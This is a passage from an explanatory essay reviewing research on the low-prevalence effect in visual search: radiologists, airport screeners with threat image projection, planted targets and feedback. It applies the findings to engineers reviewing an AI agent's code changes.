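Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the rare tools but answered too quickly. But the miss rate after corrections still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of only ten people could easily have been too small to confirm a real increase.

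Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that people often miss some types of rare targets even when they can correct themselves. A later study, *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), supports this. It showed people dashboard-camera clips, each a third of a second long, and asked whether they contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. People who could correct every answer missed 18.0% of the hazards when half the clips contained one and 34.1% when only 4% did.

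Slips therefore seem to explain some misses in fast, simple searches, but not the whole effect. Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who searched pictures for tools, took less than three seconds per picture on average. Radiologists typically take 30 to 90 seconds per scan, and Fleck and Mitroff did not expect slips to explain radiologists' misses. An engineer reading a code change is more like a radiologist, while someone who clicks "allow" on an agent's requests every few seconds is more like the participants and might benefit from an undo button to correct slips.

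### Professionals miss rare targets too

In 2013, Wolfe and three colleagues published a test of newly trained airport screeners, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners inspected X-rays of five sets of bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. This is one reason researchers have tried bursts of frequent targets and extra probe trials as remedies. However, the screeners also received feedback during the fourth set, so the improvement may not be due to prevalence alone.

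A study of breast-cancer screening came closer to everyday work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study.

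The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the session with 50% prevalence. All six readers in that session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible to people who expected to find some. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

In signal detection theory, these rates give a criterion of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the session, and a d′ of roughly 1.4 and 1.8. The higher d′ in the session hints that the radiologists were also better at telling cancers from healthy tissue when cancers were common, but with 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ is well within the range of chance.

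The comparison has an unavoidable weakness because one reading took place in a clinic and the other in an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that readers would, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also discuss an earlier laboratory study in which Gur and colleagues found no effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. But that study's accuracy measure is unaffected by changes in the criterion, and when Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence had shifted with prevalence.

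### Is it the eye or the criterion?

In July 2026, Caruso, Fox and colleagues published the largest synthesis of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with low prevalence (1–30%) and one with medium prevalence (40–60%). They expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two conditions in standard deviations.

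People's criterion was much higher at low prevalence. Caruso and colleagues subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium one, so the average effect was negative, at −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Sensitivity barely differed, with an average effect of 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). The criterion rose more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and the researchers found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

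The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects also lacked the necessary data. Even so, Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction, with a prediction interval from −3.50 to −0.10.

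If people miss rare errors mainly because they demand too much evidence, suspicion looks more useful than it did in the experiments on distrust. Whether they demand too much depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the first road-hazard experiment, 4% of clips in one session contained a hazard, and people had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.53 and a criterion (c) of 0.99. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, the best criterion would have been about 1.26, and people would have been too ready to report a hazard. Their criterion would have been about right if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm. Missing a real pedestrian in the road is much more than twice as bad, so a driver with that criterion would be demanding too much evidence.

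### How feedback can increase misses

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was larger by 0.97 in experiments that told people after each item whether they were right than in experiments that gave no feedback. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86), but it suggests that feedback after each item is not a remedy. Feedback after a whole block of trials made no reliable difference, although all six estimates for that kind of feedback came from one publication.

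Kosovicheva and colleagues varied the feedback while keeping the road clips the same, with a different group of 16 people for each version:

| Feedback after each clip | Hazards missed at 50% prevalence | Hazards missed at 4% prevalence | c at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, every time | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.99 |
| Only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.46 |

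In these experiments, the closest thing to a revealed miss was feedback given only after a person missed a hazard. People who got this feedback missed far fewer rare hazards than people who got feedback on every answer, but only slightly fewer than people who got none. The figures are rough because each person saw only 20 hazards in the 4% session.

People probably miss rare targets because most of the mistakes they make when looking for them are false alarms. For example, a person with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and no response bias (c = 0) misses 16% of targets and wrongly objects to 16% of everything else. In 1,000 items, they make about 80 mistakes of each kind at 50% prevalence, but about 16 misses and 143 false alarms at 10% prevalence. Nine out of ten of the mistakes they hear about are then false alarms, so they learn to object less.

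Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2018 experiment by Levari and others in which people judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. As blue dots fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. People also widened their idea of a threatening face and of an unethical research proposal as these became rarer. Levari's group called this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

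Lyu and colleagues produced both effects in the same people. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total, the 51 participants became less likely to call a given dot blue if they had feedback and more likely if they did not, while their sensitivity stayed about the same. They suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are answering "blue", suspect they have become too strict, and loosen their definition of blue. But people who had just worked with feedback tended to keep their stricter criterion after the feedback stopped.

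Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a T among Ls. With feedback, they missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Without feedback, their miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

However, feedback can't be essential for the low-prevalence effect, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still saw misses triple among people who could not correct their answers. They had told participants before each set of pictures how common the tools would be. People may become stricter because they know targets are rare, whether they learn this from feedback or from instructions. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback either, and mind wandering may explain much of their result.

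Engineers who review code tend to get the less useful kind of feedback, which is about false alarms rather than misses. If they object to sound code, they usually find out quickly because a closer look shows nothing wrong, but if they approve faulty code, they find out late or never. This would teach them to object less. Kosovicheva and colleagues raise a similar concern about drivers, who often learn that they braked for nothing.

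With concept change, the engineer might instead begin sending changes back for clumsy variable names as real faults became rare. A manager who counted objections would see a steady number and might assume that the engineer was still finding real faults.

### From pictures to code

The low-prevalence effect occurs even with road hazards, which have no fixed shape, so the lack of a fixed shape does not by itself protect people who are looking for errors in code or a written report. When Kosovicheva and colleagues lowered the prevalence of hazards from 10% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 36.6% to 56.9%. Half of the 32 participants had read a warning about the effect and an instruction to look out for rare hazards, but this made no significant difference.

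A loosely defined target may be easier to miss than a specific one. In *How did I miss that?*, a dozen people searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the two kinds of target were equally common, they missed 23% of the category targets and 9% of the specific ones. When only a fifth of the targets were category targets, they missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific ones. Similarly, an engineer who knows exactly what a password left in the code looks like, but has only a general idea of what a payment bug looks like, could be more likely to miss the bug.

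Each kind of error also has its own prevalence. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a smartphone game in which players search X-rays of luggage for 78 forbidden items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Yet half of the bags contained something forbidden (Medical Xpress, 2013), so players were generally used to finding things. Some of the rarest items may simply have been harder to see.

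If the same is true of code, frequent crashes and failed tests would keep an engineer good at spotting the faults that cause them. They would do little to help the engineer spot double charges, which the engineer would still rarely see. This is consistent with the life-support experiments, in which students who had seen one function fail became more careful only about that function.

The quitting threshold could matter more in code review than in a picture search, because it is much less obvious when to stop. Someone searching a picture can tell when they have looked at every object, but an engineer can always trace another path through the program or think of another unusual customer.

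Visual search is a poor model for errors that consist of something missing. Every line of the payment function may look fine, because the fault is a check that nobody wrote. To notice it, the engineer has to think of the customer who tries again. None of these experiments measured whether people stop thinking of such cases when errors are rare.

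## Do planted targets help people find real ones?

If people miss errors because errors are rare, a team can plant some to make them more common. The engineer's team lead might slip enough faulty changes into the queue that one change in ten is bad instead of one in a hundred. The engineer would presumably get better at finding planted errors, but the team needs the engineer to find more of the agent's own errors without sending back much more sound work.

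### Artificial signals

Garvey and colleagues proposed adding artificial signals to monitoring tasks in 1959, and Wilkinson tried them as an aid to inspection in 1964. Observers often grow more reluctant to report a signal as a watch goes on, and extra signals might counteract that. A later experiment on a visual task kept the frequency of real signals constant and increased the frequency of artificial ones during the session, which reduced the usual decline in performance.

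Results like this don't show why artificial signals help. Bakan found, also in 1959, that people keeping watch missed fewer signals when an extra job kept them attentive, and responding to artificial signals is a small extra job. A supervisor who knows which signals are artificial can also tell observers how well they are doing. Such feedback improves vigilance, but Diaz and Hancock note in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that it is unclear how.

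### Bursts of common targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that six failed, including making people respond slower and having two people search together. The one that worked was inserting bursts of searches in which targets were common.

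*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 bags. Half the bags in each burst contained a target, and people got feedback on them. With the bursts, people missed no more targets when targets were rare than when they were common. But their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, and they raised more false alarms because the bursts had made them more suspicious.

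Caruso and colleagues suggest that because people got feedback only during the bursts, they used the bursts to estimate how common targets were overall and kept expecting targets afterwards.

One of the other six remedies may have partly worked. According to Chen and Howe, people found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of the searches did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. So common targets may help with rare ones only if people think of both as the same sort of thing.

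Two later studies tested bursts on professionals, with better results. One tested the newly trained airport screeners who improved when threats became common, and the other, from 2011, tested cytologists checking for cervical cancer. In both, people became more willing to report a target, and this carried over to the rare targets that followed. Their d′ also rose. Chen and Howe argue that bursts raise d′ only where rarity had lowered it, as it had for the professionals' images but not for the simulated luggage.

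That doesn't explain why rarity lowers d′ for some images. Rarity may make people skip parts of the more complicated ones, like the engineer who left half the changes unopened. If so, a burst that got people to look at those parts again would restore d′.

### Spreading the planted targets out

A burst of planted targets interrupts people's real work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether scattering the targets through that work would be as effective.

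Their first experiment had 102 students look for a T among similar-looking Ls in displays of twelve letters. Each student did an ordinary block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. Each also did a block with 50 extra displays. For 50 of the students, the extras were scattered at random among the real displays, and all of them contained a T. The other 52 students got the extras in a single burst halfway through, and half of the extras contained a T. After each extra display, the student learned from a message whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked the T if there was one.

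Becker and colleagues counted only the real displays. Students found more of the real Ts in the block with planted Ts, and scattering the planted Ts worked about as well as presenting them in a burst. The false-alarm rate did not change measurably and stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

This looks like better discrimination, and the researchers lean towards that reading. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′, which can also make a change in criterion hard to see. In their fourth experiment, for example, planting targets raised the detection rate for one kind of target from 70.5% to 78.9%. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1%, a lower criterion could have produced the whole gain while raising that rate only to about 2%, which is about one extra false alarm per person in a block with 120 target-free displays. The researchers found no sign of even that increase, which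 is mild evidence for better discrimination.

### Planted targets have to resemble real ones

The second experiment tested whether planting one kind of target helps people find another. 160 students searched for either a T or an O. Half the other letters were Ls, which look like Ts, and half were Qs, which look like Os. Each block had 150 real displays, of which 15 contained a T and 15 an O. One block also had 50 planted targets, and the researchers varied the mix of Ts and Os among them.

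The table shows how much planting improved detection of a real target, depending on how many of the planted targets were of the same kind. The improvement is in standard deviations.

| Planted targets of the same kind (of 50) | Improvement in finding the real ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. If code review works the same way, planting only crashes would not help the engineer notice a double charge.

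Planted targets probably don't have to match real ones exactly. Becker and colleagues note that in the 2007 luggage experiment, people were looking for guns and knives, and the planted guns and knives were different pictures from the real ones but probably shared many features with them. The researchers also think that planting a variety of weapons might prompt people to look for weapons in general, and so help them find kinds that nobody had planted, but they had not tested this. They had deliberately made their own targets, Ts and Os, as different as possible, which makes it harder for planting one letter to help people find the other.

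### Searching longer, or looking in better places?

In the first experiment, students took an average of 2.99 seconds to decide that a display contained no T when some displays had planted targets, and 2.76 seconds when none did. The natural explanation is that they raised their quitting threshold and searched each display more thoroughly.

The third experiment tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 students as they searched for Ts and Os in displays of 24 letters. Four fifths of the planted targets were of one kind. Planting raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students did not search more thoroughly. When there was no target, they looked at 16.8 letters with planting and 16.5 without it, and took about seven seconds either way.

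The planted targets changed where students looked. If most of the planted targets were Os, students looked first at letters that resembled Os, and this bias lasted for about the first twelve letters they looked at. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for about 70% of the overall improvement. They were not reliably better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

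The two results don't necessarily conflict. Becker and colleagues suggest that students using an eye tracker may already have been trying hard to avoid misses, so planting targets could do less to make them more thorough. Search times also varied more with 24 letters than with 12, so a small slowdown would be harder to detect. In the second and fourth experiments, which used 12 letters and no eye tracker, planting again slowed the "no target" responses by about 5%.

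So planting targets may well make people search a little longer, but they can benefit without doing so. Extra time also seems to help little by itself. In the second experiment, students spent longer on displays without targets but got no better at finding the kind of target that nobody had planted, perhaps because they spent the extra time on letters that looked like the planted ones. Other attempts to make people search more thoroughly have also done little. For example, showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not reduce their misses.

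Search time is a poor way to tell whether planted errors are working, because an engineer might spend longer on each change looking for the last bug that the team lead planted.

### Do people need to be told about the planted targets?

A planted target that someone points out afterwards makes targets seem more common and also tells people how well they are doing. The fourth experiment separated these two effects. It again used Ts and Os, with four fifths of the planted targets of one kind, but only 43 of the 81 students got feedback on them. The other 38 could not tell the planted displays from the real ones.

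Planting improved detection of the more frequently planted target by 0.55 standard deviations in the group that got feedback and 0.54 in the group that didn't, so feedback added nothing measurable for that target. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making a particular kind of target seem more common, which leads people to look for it. They reached this conclusion by elimination, since feedback was the main alternative they tested.

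Feedback may still matter for targets that are seldom planted. Students who got feedback improved slightly at finding the less frequently planted target, while those without it did not improve. This is weak evidence, because the improvement is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that planting made things worse. A plausible explanation is that students without feedback missed about 30% of the planted targets, and a missed target can't make targets seem more common.

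The group with feedback also found more targets overall, 75.1% against 68.0%, and the researchers think feedback may have motivated them. However, these figures include the ordinary blocks, in which nobody got feedback, and the gap between the groups did not reliably differ between those blocks and the rest. Some of the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group.

Feedback on every item made the low-prevalence effect worse in the earlier experiments, probably because most of the mistakes it revealed were false alarms. Feedback on scattered planted targets avoids this because those displays all contain a target, so the only possible mistake is a miss. A team that plants errors could therefore show the engineer which ones they missed without also teaching them to object less.

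### Planted targets or a second reader?

In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. Chen and Howe wondered whether the second radiologist's time would be better spent on planted cancers. They tested the idea in two experiments using simplified images, each with 34 people who had no medical training.

Under *double screening*, the method then used in Australia, two people searched every image independently and a third settled any disagreement. Under the alternative, only one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images, called catch trials, which always contained a target. Real targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, and the catch trials raised the overall share to 44%. The searchers knew about the catch trials and got feedback on them. A reviewer then checked whatever the searcher had flagged in the ordinary images, and a second reviewer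 checked anything the first rejected. A target counted as found if either reviewer agreed with the searcher.

The first experiment used letters, and the second used pale ovals that looked more like tumours. Chen and Howe reported their results as odds:

| Odds that this was higher with catch trials than with double screening | Letters | Tumour-like ovals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real targets found | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
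| False-alarm rate | 6 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |

With the ovals, the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to around 20%, and people showed no sign of getting better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

The experiments compared one person with catch trials against two people, so the catch trials had to make up for the loss of the second reader before they could show any benefit. They never compared one person with catch trials against one person without them, so the results aren't evidence that planted targets don't work.

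Suppose each searcher finds 70% of the targets and each reviewer confirms 90% of the real targets they see. If the two searchers miss targets independently, double screening finds about 87% of the targets. A single searcher with two reviewers finds only 69%. To match double screening, that searcher would have to spot 88% of the targets instead of 70%. The gap is smaller if both searchers tend to miss the same targets, as Wolfe's group found in 2007. If they always miss the same ones, the second searcher adds nothing, and a single searcher with two reviewers needs to spot only 71% to match double screening.

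The catch trials appear to have more than closed this gap in the number of targets found, but with more false alarms. Their main effect was probably to make searchers more willing to report a target. So if a software team has time for either a second reviewer or a set of planted errors, planting is not necessarily the better choice. That depends partly on how often the two reviewers would miss the same errors.

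The searchers also knew that the catch trials were added to raise the number of targets, so in principle they could have ignored those trials when judging how common real targets were. They still became more willing to report a target, so experience may affect people more than knowledge does. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* also notes that expectations about prevalence affect a search differently when they come from experience than from instructions.

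The two kinds of image also differed in how many false alarms they produced. The letters were easy to tell from the background, so people could become readier to report one without making many mistakes. The ovals were easy to confuse with the background, so the same change produced many more false alarms. The displays in the 2026 experiments were fairly easy, since students almost never reported a letter that wasn't there. Reviewing code is probably more like looking for the ovals, because correct code often looks odd and errors are often hard to see. Planting errors in code might therefore cause more false alarms than the 2026 results suggest.

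### Changing only what people believe

If planting works by making people think targets are common, telling them so might be enough. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues tested this with false feedback. When people correctly said a display contained no target, the experimenters told them 20% of the time that they had missed one. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, which Peltier and Becker interpret as a change in criterion.

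However, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) point out in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* that Schwark's participants also won points for correct answers and lost them for mistakes. The false feedback may have worked partly through the points. Kunar and her co-authors removed the points and gave 60 people without medical training 500 mammograms to search, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each of the first four blocks, two groups read false figures. One group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. The other read that they were missing about 16%. A third group got no feedback.

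The false praise had no effect. People who thought they were missing 40% of cancers missed fewer than those without feedback, by 1.6 standard deviations, but their false-alarm rate was higher by 1.3 standard deviations. They also took longer to decide that a mammogram was clear, and d′ did not differ measurably between the groups.

These people had not seen any extra cancers, so believing that they were missing too many was enough to make them more suspicious, but apparently not to make them better at telling a cancer from healthy tissue. That fits the eye-tracking result, in which seeing many targets of one kind led students to look at the right letters, since a message about a person's miss rate doesn't show them where to look.

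The experiment doesn't isolate beliefs about frequency, though, because its message was about how many cancers people missed. Someone can miss 40% of cancers whether cancers are common or rare. Schwark's false feedback comes closer to isolating those beliefs, because each imaginary miss also implied an additional target.

Kunar and colleagues also tried warning people about both misses and false alarms. They told half of another 40 people that they were making too many of each. These people raised more false alarms than the others and did not miss reliably fewer cancers, though with only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have overlooked a moderate reduction in misses.

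People's reports of their own effort poorly matched what they did. The group that believed it was missing 40% of cancers reported the least effort and the least careful scanning, but it spent the longest on mammograms without cancer and missed the fewest cancers. An employer relying on a survey would have wrongly concluded that the criticism had backfired.

Motivating people can also help, even without telling them anything false. In the same series of experiments, people who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer Ts among Ls, and their d′ was higher. The pledge made no difference to people searching mammograms, but a passage about how their work might help to save lives reduced missed cancers, with no measurable rise in false alarms. These benefits are at odds with the experiments in which neither urging Mackworth's clock watchers to pay attention nor warning people about rare road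 hazards helped. Each of these comparisons in Kunar's series had 20 people per group, so the inconsistency may be partly due to chance.

### What improved, and for how long

The table compares the results by whether people became better at discriminating or only readier to report a target.

| What people received | Sensitivity (d′) | Readiness to report a target | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
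| Bursts in simulated luggage, 2007 | About the same | Higher | Between bursts, one for every 100 bags |
| Bursts for screeners and cytologists | Higher | Higher | In the bursts and the searches that followed |
| Scattered planted letters, Becker and colleagues | Probably higher | Unclear | While planting continued |
| Catch trials instead of a second reader, Chen and Howe | Unclear for letters, about the same for ovals | Higher | While planting continued |
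| Exaggerated miss rates, Kunar and colleagues | About the same | Higher | Over 500 images, with a message after each of the first four blocks |

In nearly all of these studies, people became more willing to report a target. The best evidence that they also got better at telling targets from non-targets comes from the professionals, and from the eye movements of students looking for letters like the planted ones.

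None of these studies shows a lasting effect after the planting stopped. Chen and Howe planted targets throughout because earlier work suggested that the effect of a burst of targets wears off within a few dozen searches. Becker and colleagues assumed something similar. They began each block of their first experiment with 50 practice displays, 10% of which contained targets, so that students would adjust to rare targets before the test.

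At twenty changes a day, a few dozen searches would take the engineer about two days. If the team copied the 2007 experiment, it would give the engineer a burst of 40 changes for every 100 real ones. The engineer would spend two days out of every seven reviewing changes that nobody intended to use, and the effect might still wear off between bursts.

The studies also planted targets far more often than an AI system is likely to fail visibly. The 2007 luggage experiment planted ten targets for every real one, and Becker and colleagues planted two for every real one when they scattered Ts through the work. The smallest number that helped was ten planted letters of one kind in a block of 200 displays, or one in twenty, and the benefit was small. The engineer's agent fails a test about once in three hundred changes. Such failures would probably be too rare to have the same effect, even if the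 engineer took them as a sign that errors are common.

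## What happened where fake threats became part of the job?

In the laboratory, the benefit of planted targets seems to wear off soon after the planting stops. Many airports, however, have kept planting them for more than two decades, using *threat image projection* (TIP), software that inserts pictures of fake threats into the X-ray images that screeners inspect. One European airport recorded about 1.2 million fakes in four years. If planted errors keep people good at finding real ones, the effect should be visible at airports.

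### From image library to staff record

TIP starts with a library of X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other forbidden items. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began installing TIP at large airports in 2000, the library held nearly 2,400 images, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?*. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from a European airport that had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, which showed every item from four angles.

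The software chooses bags at random and places a fake threat at a random position in each chosen bag's X-ray. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags. According to the manufacturer Rapiscan, managers can change how often fakes appear, which kinds appear and how long screeners have to respond.

Each fake threat is a planted error, and screeners learn within seconds if they missed it. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fake, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff examine the bag further, for example by searching it. If the screener doesn't respond to a fake in time, a message reports the miss. The American system of 2000 also stopped the conveyor belt and told the screener to search the bag.

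The system records each hit and miss, and employers use these to calculate a hit rate, often over six months. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain, and many airports make them pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their hit rates.

Screeners of checked luggage often sit away from the bags, so the system can show them an X-ray of a whole bag that isn't there. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and discard the unconvincing ones. They can also mix in images of harmless bags to count false alarms. Fake bags don't work at an ordinary checkpoint, where the screener can see the bags on the belt.

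### What airports want from the fakes

Airports use TIP to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback and measure their performance. A system could do one of these well and another badly.

TIP makes threats more common, but they remain rare. At the European airport, fakes of all kinds appeared in 2.9% of bags. In one of the airport's libraries, about 15% of the images were guns, so if the software chose each image equally often, a fake gun would appear in roughly one bag in 230. By comparison, the lowest rate that helped in the laboratory experiments with planted letters was one planted letter of the same kind in every twenty displays.

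Screeners may also ignore the fakes when they judge how common threats are. CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British centre for security research, explains that people's expectation of seeing a target builds slowly as they do a task and depends more on long-term experience than on the last few trials. Years of TIP should raise that expectation, provided the fakes look real enough to count as threats. Screeners who recognise a gun as fake learn nothing from it about how often passengers carry guns.

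The case for feedback is stronger, because real threats are so rare that without fakes, screeners would almost never find out how well they detect them. At the European airport, the average screener saw 345 fakes in six months. A screener who caught 88% of them, the average detection rate at an airport in another study, would hear about roughly 41 misses in that time, which might be more than an engineer who reviews code hears about in a career.

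### Can screeners tell a fake?

Some screeners told an ethnographer that they recognised certain fakes because the images looked artificial. If that happened often, TIP could train screeners to look for software glitches instead of bombs, and the hit rate would measure how well they found them.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports what 51 professional screeners thought of 600 TIP images from their airport. They judged that 17% had a placement fault, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 15% had poor alignment, such as a bomb at an angle when everything around it lay flat. At least one of these faults affected 24% of the images. Screeners also considered the scenario unrealistic in 26% of the images, such as one with a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. About a third of the images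 had a fault, an unrealistic scenario or both.

Most of the problems were in images of trays of loose items. When the software put a threat among shoes, jackets and wallets, 65% of the images had a fault or showed an unrealistic scenario, compared with 8% when it put the threat in a bag.

The same research group then measured how much the faults helped people find the threats. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners from a large European airport each check the same 600 X-ray images in a simulated screening task. A quarter of the images contained a threat. The researchers estimated each fault's effect after accounting for how hard the threat was to recognise, how much other items covered it and how cluttered the bag was.

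Poor alignment raised the detection rate for fake threats by about 6.5 percentage points. Placement faults made no measurable difference, perhaps because a screener has to notice the bomb before noticing that it passes through a shoe. Only about one image in six was badly aligned, so removing the fault would raise the airport's overall miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners at this airport found 88% of the fakes, but they would have found only about one in six if they had relied on poor alignment alone.

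Easy bags distort the results more than glitches do. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images of simple bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. The software often puts a fake bomb in a nearly empty tray, but a terrorist would presumably hide a real one in a cluttered bag. Screeners can therefore score well on TIP and still be worse at finding threats that somebody has tried to hide.

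The researchers analysed existing images and did not vary the faults experimentally, so these estimates depend on their assumptions about which features of an image affect which others. The images came from older machines that show each bag from one angle, and newer three-dimensional scanners may produce different faults.

### What the scores measure

If employers use screeners' hit rates to decide who needs retraining, those rates must reflect more than luck. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) tested this by comparing each screener's hit rates on even- and odd-numbered days. For 333 checkpoint screeners, the correlation was only 0.33 even after seven months, so a screener's hit rate on one set of days was a poor guide to their rate on the other. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, the correlation was 0.70 after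 one month and 0.94 after sixteen.

Part of the difference arose because the checkpoint fakes were too easy. Nearly everyone caught nearly all of them, so the differences between people were mostly luck. The checked-luggage system also used ready-made images of whole bags, so a fake's difficulty didn't depend on where the software placed the threat.

Buser and colleagues found better results with far more data. They studied 728 checkpoint screeners over four years and calculated how many fakes each screener had to see for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. About 100 were enough while the average hit rate stayed below 90%, but by the last six months it took 189. For decisions that affect someone's job, experts recommend raising the 70% threshold to at least 80%. That would have taken 324 fakes in the last six months, and 82% of the screeners had seen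 fewer.

The scores became less informative because the average hit rate rose and screeners' scores clustered near the top. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the library's images, since the airport was required to replace only a tenth of them each year. A rising TIP score is therefore poor evidence that screeners are getting better at finding real threats.

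Screeners can also raise their hit rate by objecting to more bags. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual checkpoint screeners reported a threat in anywhere from 0% to 19% of bags that contained no fake. Some of these reports were of real forbidden items, but a range this wide suggests that some screeners object much more readily than others. Suppose two screeners have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.5, but one wrongly objects to 2% of harmless bags and the other to 19%. The first will catch 67% of the threats and the second 95%, so a rule based on the hit rate would send only the first for retraining.

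Even d′ may be the wrong measure here, because it assumes that the bell curves for bags with threats and harmless bags are equally wide. Studies of X-ray screening suggest that the curve for bags with threats is about 1.7 times as wide. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) recommends an alternative that allows for this difference.

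### Do high scorers find real weapons?

Airports and governments also run *covert tests*, in which someone tries to carry a real forbidden item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 such tests at the European airport with the TIP scores of the screeners involved. They included only tests with the item in a bag. Screeners caught 79% of the items.

Screeners with better TIP scores did better on the covert tests. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study is the best evidence that TIP measures a real skill. Two of its four authors also work at a centre that makes software for analysing TIP data, as CASRA's *Science & Security*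 (2018) describes. That seems a minor concern, because one would expect people who are good at finding pictures of bombs to be good at finding bombs.

The result does not show that TIP gave them the skill, because every screener in the study worked with TIP. Those who scored well might have found just as many real weapons without it.

### Does TIP keep screeners alert?

Screeners still miss more fakes late in a busy session. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, summarise a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez of TIP records from sessions of up to 30 minutes. Screeners' hit rate stayed level when they handled few bags per minute. When they handled more than 5.4, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At that pace, with fakes inserted at the usual rates, a screener would see two to six of them in half an hour, which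 was not enough to prevent the decline.

The 2023 study itself followed 41 screeners for four months and let about half of them work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their hit rate again fell only when the workload was high, when they also worked faster. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged only about 35 minutes, so the results for the full hour come from people who felt able to continue.

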